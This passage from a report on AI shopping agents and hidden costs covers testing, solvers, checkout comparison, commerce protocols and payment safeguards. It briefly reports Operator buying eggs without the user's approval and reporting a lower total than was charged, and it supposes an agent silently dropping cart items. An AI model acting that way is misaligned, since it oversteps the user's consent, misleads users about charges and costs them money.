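You can estimate the failure rate statistically from the number of failures, but the limits are value judgments. A user on a tight budget may care about overpaying by 1.00, while someone who values convenience may not mind overpaying by 5.00. The sample rule is stricter about wrong reports than about overpayments because a user who has seen a false total can't give informed approval and has less reason to cancel. Someone who cares only about the money lost could reasonably be stricter about overpayments.

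The acceptable risk of rejecting a good agent is also a value judgment. An agent that overpays in 3% of orders meets the 5% standard, but it would exceed the limit of 8 failures in 300 tasks slightly more than half the time. A larger test would reject fewer such agents. With 300 tasks, the tester could reject fewer of them only by raising the limit, which would also pass more agents that overpay too often.

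## Reducing the errors before release

If an agent makes more errors than the release limits allow, the developer should use its traces to choose a fix. For example, an agent that never opens the checkout may need to search further, while one that reads every fee but misapplies a threshold may need a calculator. The developer should make one change at a time and rerun the paired cases after each. Before deciding whether to release the agent, the developer should test it on new tasks, because an agent can improve on 300 familiar tasks without improving on others.

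### Naming the payable total as the goal

The easiest change is to add a few sentences to the agent's standing instructions, such as: "By 'cheapest', the user means the lowest total charge, including delivery, fees and taxes. If a shop has a minimum order, work out the cost of meeting it before you rule the shop out. Decline optional charges that the user didn't ask for."

The new instructions address mistakes in interpreting the request. Some evidence suggests that such wording matters. A specific goal largely kept the models in Tool-Lab from skipping information that cost money, and Operator found the full price of the internet plan once Fowler asked for taxes and fees. But neither test required a choice between shops with different delivery fees, so it's unclear how much the instructions would help with that choice. Pair 4 in the small test plan measures this directly. If the instructions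 work, the agent should do as well when asked for "cheapest" as when asked for "lowest total including delivery".

The developer also has to remove any instruction that conflicts with the new ones, such as one to buy the closest match before the agent runs out of steps. The user's own terms have to override the new instructions, because a user who wants the cheapest eggs that can arrive before breakfast may need the priority delivery that the agent would otherwise decline.

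Better instructions may get an agent to look for fees, but it can still add them up wrong or forget them when it moves to the next shop.

### A calculator or a solver

Giving an agent a calculator fixes only its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues gave the agents in ShoppingBench a tool that computes discounts and budgets, and GPT-4.1 still failed most of the voucher tasks. In the pet supplement case, GPT-4.1 subtracted correctly, but the voucher didn't apply.

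A solver applies the order rules in its own code. The agent enters each shop's prices, minimum order, delivery fee and free-delivery threshold, and the solver returns the cheapest valid order. The agent therefore can't treat 24.60 as enough for a 25.00 threshold. This should help most when an agent runs without thinking, a mode in which GPT-5.5 often missed the best coupons in ComboShoppingBench.

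The tool's result can be wrong if the agent enters wrong numbers or leaves some out. In the invented egg-shop example, suppose the user wants one carton and the agent leaves B's delivery fee blank. If the tool counts the blank as zero, it prices B's order at 8.00 and ranks it ahead of C's at 12.00, although B's order really costs 14.00. The tool should therefore accept "unknown" as an entry and return a list of the fees the agent still has to look up.

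The tester should keep a separate solver for the answer key, even though it would be convenient to give the agent the same one. An error in shared code would make a wrong order match a wrong key, and the order would pass the test.

### Comparing totals at checkout

An agent can avoid much of the calculation by using the total that each shop's own software works out. It fills a cart at every shop that could plausibly be cheapest, reads the total on the last page before payment, and only then chooses. For an order from a single shop, the procedure is:

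1. Start a record that stays in the model's context for the whole run. Enter the products, quantity, address, delivery time and acceptable extras.
2. Search each shop, and record the listed prices and any order rules on the page.
3. Work out the lowest total each shop could charge. Take the price of the goods or the minimum order, whichever is higher, subtract any possible discount, and add the charges already known.
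4. Choose the unchecked shop with the smallest of these figures, and put the goods in its cart. If the cart is below the minimum order, add the cheapest acceptable goods that reach it. If the gap to free delivery is smaller than the delivery fee, look for a filler item that lowers the total.
5. Go to the last page before payment, remove optional charges, and record the total and every charge in it.
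6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no unchecked shop could beat the best total in the record.
7. Return to the checkout with the best total, make sure it hasn't changed, and ask the user to approve it. Empty the other carts.

For one carton of eggs, the lowest possible totals are 8.00 at B, 11.00 at C and 20.00 at A, whose minimum order appears in the search results. The agent checks B and finds a total of 14.00, then checks C and finds 12.00. It can then order from C without checking A, because A's total can't be less than 20.00.

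The table shows the number of steps for these three shops, assuming that an agent needs two steps to open and search a shop, and four to add the eggs, open the cart, open the checkout and select a saved address. The totals exclude the user's approval, which every version needs.

| Part of the run | Go by listed price | Check all three checkouts | Skip shops that can't win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and search three shops | 6 | 6 | 6 |
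| Take carts to checkout | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Raise A's cart to its minimum order | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return to the cheapest checkout | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Place the order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty the other carts | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total steps | 12 | 23 | 16 |

Checking all three checkouts takes 11 more steps than choosing by listed price, or 4 more if the agent skips A. GPT-5.4 cost about 2.4 cents a step in WebMall, so the extra steps would cost about 26 cents, or 10 cents without A. Either way, the agent pays 12.00 at C instead of 27.00 at A.

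The number of steps grows with the number of shops. On the same assumptions, checking the checkout at each of seven shops would take 51 steps, one more than WebMall's limit. An agent comparing many shops therefore needs either the bounds in step 3 or a higher step limit.

This procedure addresses failures to find a rule or keep track of it, since the agent has to carry only a few numbers from shop to shop. It also makes some mistakes in applying rules less likely. The evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that viewing product details correlated strongly with success across all four kinds of request in ShoppingBench. That fits the idea that agents should open more pages before choosing, but stronger models may just view more details and also succeed more often. WebMall's notepad, which resembles the record in step 1, had mixed results.

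Some errors would remain. The agent can't compare a shop that blocks it or requires an account the user doesn't have. It can also miss that splitting an order between two shops is cheapest, because finding the best split would take a solver.

### Training a small model to shop

If instructions and tools aren't enough, the developer can train the model. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They had GPT-4.1 attempt 2,410 training requests, kept only the runs that succeeded completely, and took 5,552 steps from them. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen to reproduce the reasoning and tool call at each step.

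The researchers then trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Qwen produced four responses to each prompt. Each response earned points for using the right format and for matching the name, parameters and values of a target tool call. The table shows the percentage of test requests that succeeded.

| Request | Qwen before training | After supervised training | After both stages | GPT-4.1 |
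|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 36.4 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| Product behind a factual question | 18.7 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 62.0 |
| Several products from one shop | 8.8 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 46.4 |
| Voucher and budget | 8.4 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| All requests | 18.0 | 43.6 | 48.7 | 48.2 |

This is a large gain for about 11 hours of training on one machine with eight graphics processors. The trained model did about as well as GPT-4.1 on vouchers and budgets, since the 2.8-point gap is 7 tasks out of 250. It still failed two-thirds of the voucher and budget tasks. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score on factual questions by 6 points, so a developer has to retest every skill after training, not only the one that needed work.

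The result shows that a small model can learn a multi-step shopping routine from a larger one, but not that the small model would check fees, because the simulated shop charges no delivery fee and the training rewarded matching tool calls regardless of the order's cost. The training and test requests also came from the same shop and were written the same way, so some of the gain may not carry over to other shops.

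To train against hidden-cost errors, a developer could base the reward on the payable total. A simple version is the lowest available total divided by the agent's total. The reward would be zero if the order was refused or placed without approval. For one carton of eggs, ordering from C would earn 1.00, from B 0.86 and from A 0.44. The developer could also reduce the reward if the agent reported the result incorrectly. In principle, such a reward could improve all five steps, from interpreting the request to reporting the result. The training shops would need varied fees and, as in the test plan, some controls where the lowest listed price is the right choice.

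### Getting the bill as structured data

A shop can also address failures to find or read a fee by sending its charges as labelled data, so that the agent doesn't have to find them on a page. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested four ways of connecting agents to WebMall's shops, using the same 91 tasks and averaging the results over four models from 2025.

| Connection to the shops | Score on cheapest-product tasks | Score on cart and checkout tasks | Average cost of any task |
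|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.61 | 0.77 | $0.52 |
| A search index of the shops' pages, with functions for the cart | 0.68 | 0.86 | $0.10 |
| Tools that each shop defines in its own way | 0.63 | 0.92 | $0.27 |
| Tools with a common format for search results | 0.60 | 0.91 | $0.10 |

The score, F1, falls when an agent misses correct offers or includes wrong ones. Shop tools made carts and checkouts more reliable and cut costs, but they barely changed how well agents found the lowest price. The shops had no delivery fees to discover, so we can't tell from the experiment how much labelled fees would help. Shop tools would still make it cheaper to compare checkout totals.

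The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol both carry carts and bills. OpenAI, Stripe and Meta maintain the first, according to xpay's *ACP*, and Google, Shopify, Walmart and other companies back the second. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, carries proof of what the user authorized and leaves the contents of the bill to a commerce protocol.

The table compares the two protocols that carry bills. Its Agentic Commerce Protocol column follows OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, whose examples use a version from September 2025.

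| Information | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A price for each option, and the chosen option's price in the totals | An extension with methods, prices and arrival times |
| Discounts | Separate amounts for items and for the whole order | An extension for codes and promotions |
| Taxes and other fees | One amount for taxes and one for fees | The list of totals, which may be incomplete before checkout |
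| Payable total | Required to equal the sum of its parts | The list of totals |
| Minimum order | No error code of its own | An error code for an order value below the minimum |
| Total changed since the last step | The shop returns the whole cart again | A warning |

OpenAI's examples show why an agent has to compare totals at the same stage of checkout. An item costs $3.00 plus $0.30 tax, so the total is $3.30 before the shop has an address. Once it has one, the total is $4.30 with standard delivery or $8.30 with express. An agent that compares this shop's $3.30 with another's $4.00 including delivery would choose the wrong shop, even though every number it read was correct. The agent should therefore wait to compare totals until each shop has an address and a delivery option.

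The same can happen under the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose *Cart Capability* lets a shop that doesn't know the address leave delivery out of a cart until checkout. Labelled data, like web pages, can therefore have a late disclosure point.

OpenAI's version has no field for a minimum order or a free-delivery threshold. Its listed error codes cover problems such as an out-of-stock item or a declined payment, and the closest match for an order below the minimum is the general code "invalid". The shop can state the minimum in a text message, which the model then has to read and apply. An agent may be able to find a free-delivery threshold only by changing the cart and watching the delivery price. xpay lists a later revision, from April 2026, which may differ.

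Google documents an error code for unmet minimum orders in the Universal Commerce Protocol, "totals_invalid_minimum_not_met". The shop can mark an error as recoverable, which means the agent can change the cart and try again. But the error comes only after the agent has built a cart, and Google's description of the code doesn't mention a field for the missing amount. The protocol's detailed specification for food ordering, where minimum orders are common, was still marked as coming soon. Shopify already uses a version of the protocol dated 25 August 2026, so a tester should record the version with each run.

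Labelled data can also be wrong. OpenAI requires amounts in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a tax of 30 cents as "0.30". AP2's documentation has a similar error, with a spending limit of "100.50" in a field that should hold whole cents. Software that misreads these amounts can be wrong by a factor of 100, so the developer's code should check the units and the sum before the agent uses a total.

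When a shop's earlier data differ from its checkout, the agent should use the checkout's figures. OpenAI calls the cart that the shop returns in each reply "authoritative", so the agent should discard older prices. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a changed total triggers only a warning, and the purchase can continue unless the developer's code stops it. A tester can raise the total by 5.00 between the cart and the checkout and see whether the agent compares the shops again. It also helps to build the same cart on the shop's website and compare the totals, since a protocol can't ensure that both channels charge the same price.

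### Blocking a payment that doesn't match

The remedies so far reduce mistakes but can't rule them out, so a final check should run in ordinary code outside the model, just before payment. The code reads the total from the shop and compares it with the amount the user approved. If the total is higher, or the shop, goods or address have changed, it blocks the payment.

*Agentic checkout*, documentation for a payment wallet, describes such a check. The agent gives the wallet a checkout session and a maximum amount. The wallet fetches the cart from the shop again and uses that version instead of the agent's account. It then checks the kinds of goods, the price of each item, the shop's web address and the total. If Fowler had approved the $19.68 that Operator reported, a check like this would have stopped the $31.43 payment.

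This catches a wrong reported total before it costs money, but not a bad choice. If the agent correctly reports that A's eggs cost 27.00 and the user approves, the code pays 27.00 even though C charges 12.00.

A spending limit caps that loss. With a limit of 15.00, the agent can't order from A, and the most it can overpay is 3.00. But users have to set the limit before they know the cheapest total. If they set it too low, the agent can't order at all, and if they set it at 50.00, the agent can still order from any of the three shops.

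### Limits on what goes into the cart

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits on the amount of one payment, the total over repeated payments, the permitted shops and the items. The user can approve a finished checkout, or approve the limits in advance and let the agent shop alone. Either way, the companies that verify the mandate must do so in deterministic code, so a model's judgment can't override a limit.

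The limit on items can block the cheapest order, because the cart must contain exactly the listed items in the listed quantities. Suppose a user authorizes three cartons of eggs from Shop B, where adding two lemons would qualify the order for free delivery and lower the bill from 30.00 to 25.20. The lemons aren't on the list, so the shop has to reject the cheaper cart. A mandate for one carton would have ruled out four cartons from Mercato, even if Mercato was cheaper. A single mandate of this kind also can't cover an order split between two checkouts.

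A shop can respond to an unmet limit by asking the user to decide, and the user could then approve the lemons. A tester should include this case because an agent might instead drop the lemons without telling the user and pay 30.00.

### When asking the user helps

Confirmation lets the user catch a mistake in any of the five steps, but its value depends on what the screen shows. In the lemon run, the model would have asked the user to approve 24.60, while the shop charged 30.60. The total on the screen should therefore come from the shop's data, not the model's message. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* similarly forbids language models from running the screen on which the user gives consent.

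A user who sees only "eggs, 27.00" may not realize that another shop charges less, even if the total is correct. The screen should list the quantity, every charge, and the lowest total from another shop. It should also name any shop whose total the agent couldn't find. Adding the other shops' results takes little extra work if the agent has already compared the checkouts.

The agent also has to ask for approval before it buys anything. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* reports OpenAI's statement in July 2025 that ChatGPT's agent would request permission before a purchase. But OpenAI had said much the same about Operator, which bought the eggs without asking, so a tester should measure how often the agent asks. An agent that asks before 95% of purchases still makes one in 20 without approval, while the sample release rule allows no unapproved purchases in 300 tasks.

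It's safer to enforce confirmation in the payment code than to rely on the model to ask. The code can require a one-time approval that only the confirmation screen can issue, so an agent that forgets to ask can't pay. The approval should cover a single task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The agent may still be able to buy the shirt, because the user gave it general access to the account weeks earlier. Fowler's saved credit card created the same risk.

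Users who see the same confirmation screen for every small order may stop reading it. A developer could let the agent buy without asking below a limit the user has chosen, and have it ask again whenever the total, shop or quantity differs from what the user approved.

### Who bears the loss

If these checks fail, the user may have to pay. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026. When a customer authorizes Google's Gemini to shop there, Target treats the agent's purchases as "transactions authorized by you" and makes the customer responsible for reviewing them. The normal return policy still applies, which could help with an unwanted coat but probably less with groceries or a delivery fee.

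In autumn 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks urged customers to be careful about the permissions they give to shopping agents, the broadcaster KSL reported. US rules let cardholders dispute unauthorized charges and certain billing errors, but the banks say a customer who authorized an agent to buy may have to pay even if the agent misunderstood the request.

Better records would help settle such disputes. AP2's signed mandates can show what the user approved and what each company saw, but as Luitel points out, the protocol doesn't decide who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's request to the shop's and the payment service's records.

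Good records may even make a hidden-cost error harder for the user to dispute. If an agent with a limit of 30.00 buys eggs from A for 27.00, every record shows an authorized purchase within the limit. To show the agent's mistake, the user would need the original request for the cheapest eggs and evidence that C would have charged 12.00. A developer can supply both by saving the request and the totals from each checkout.
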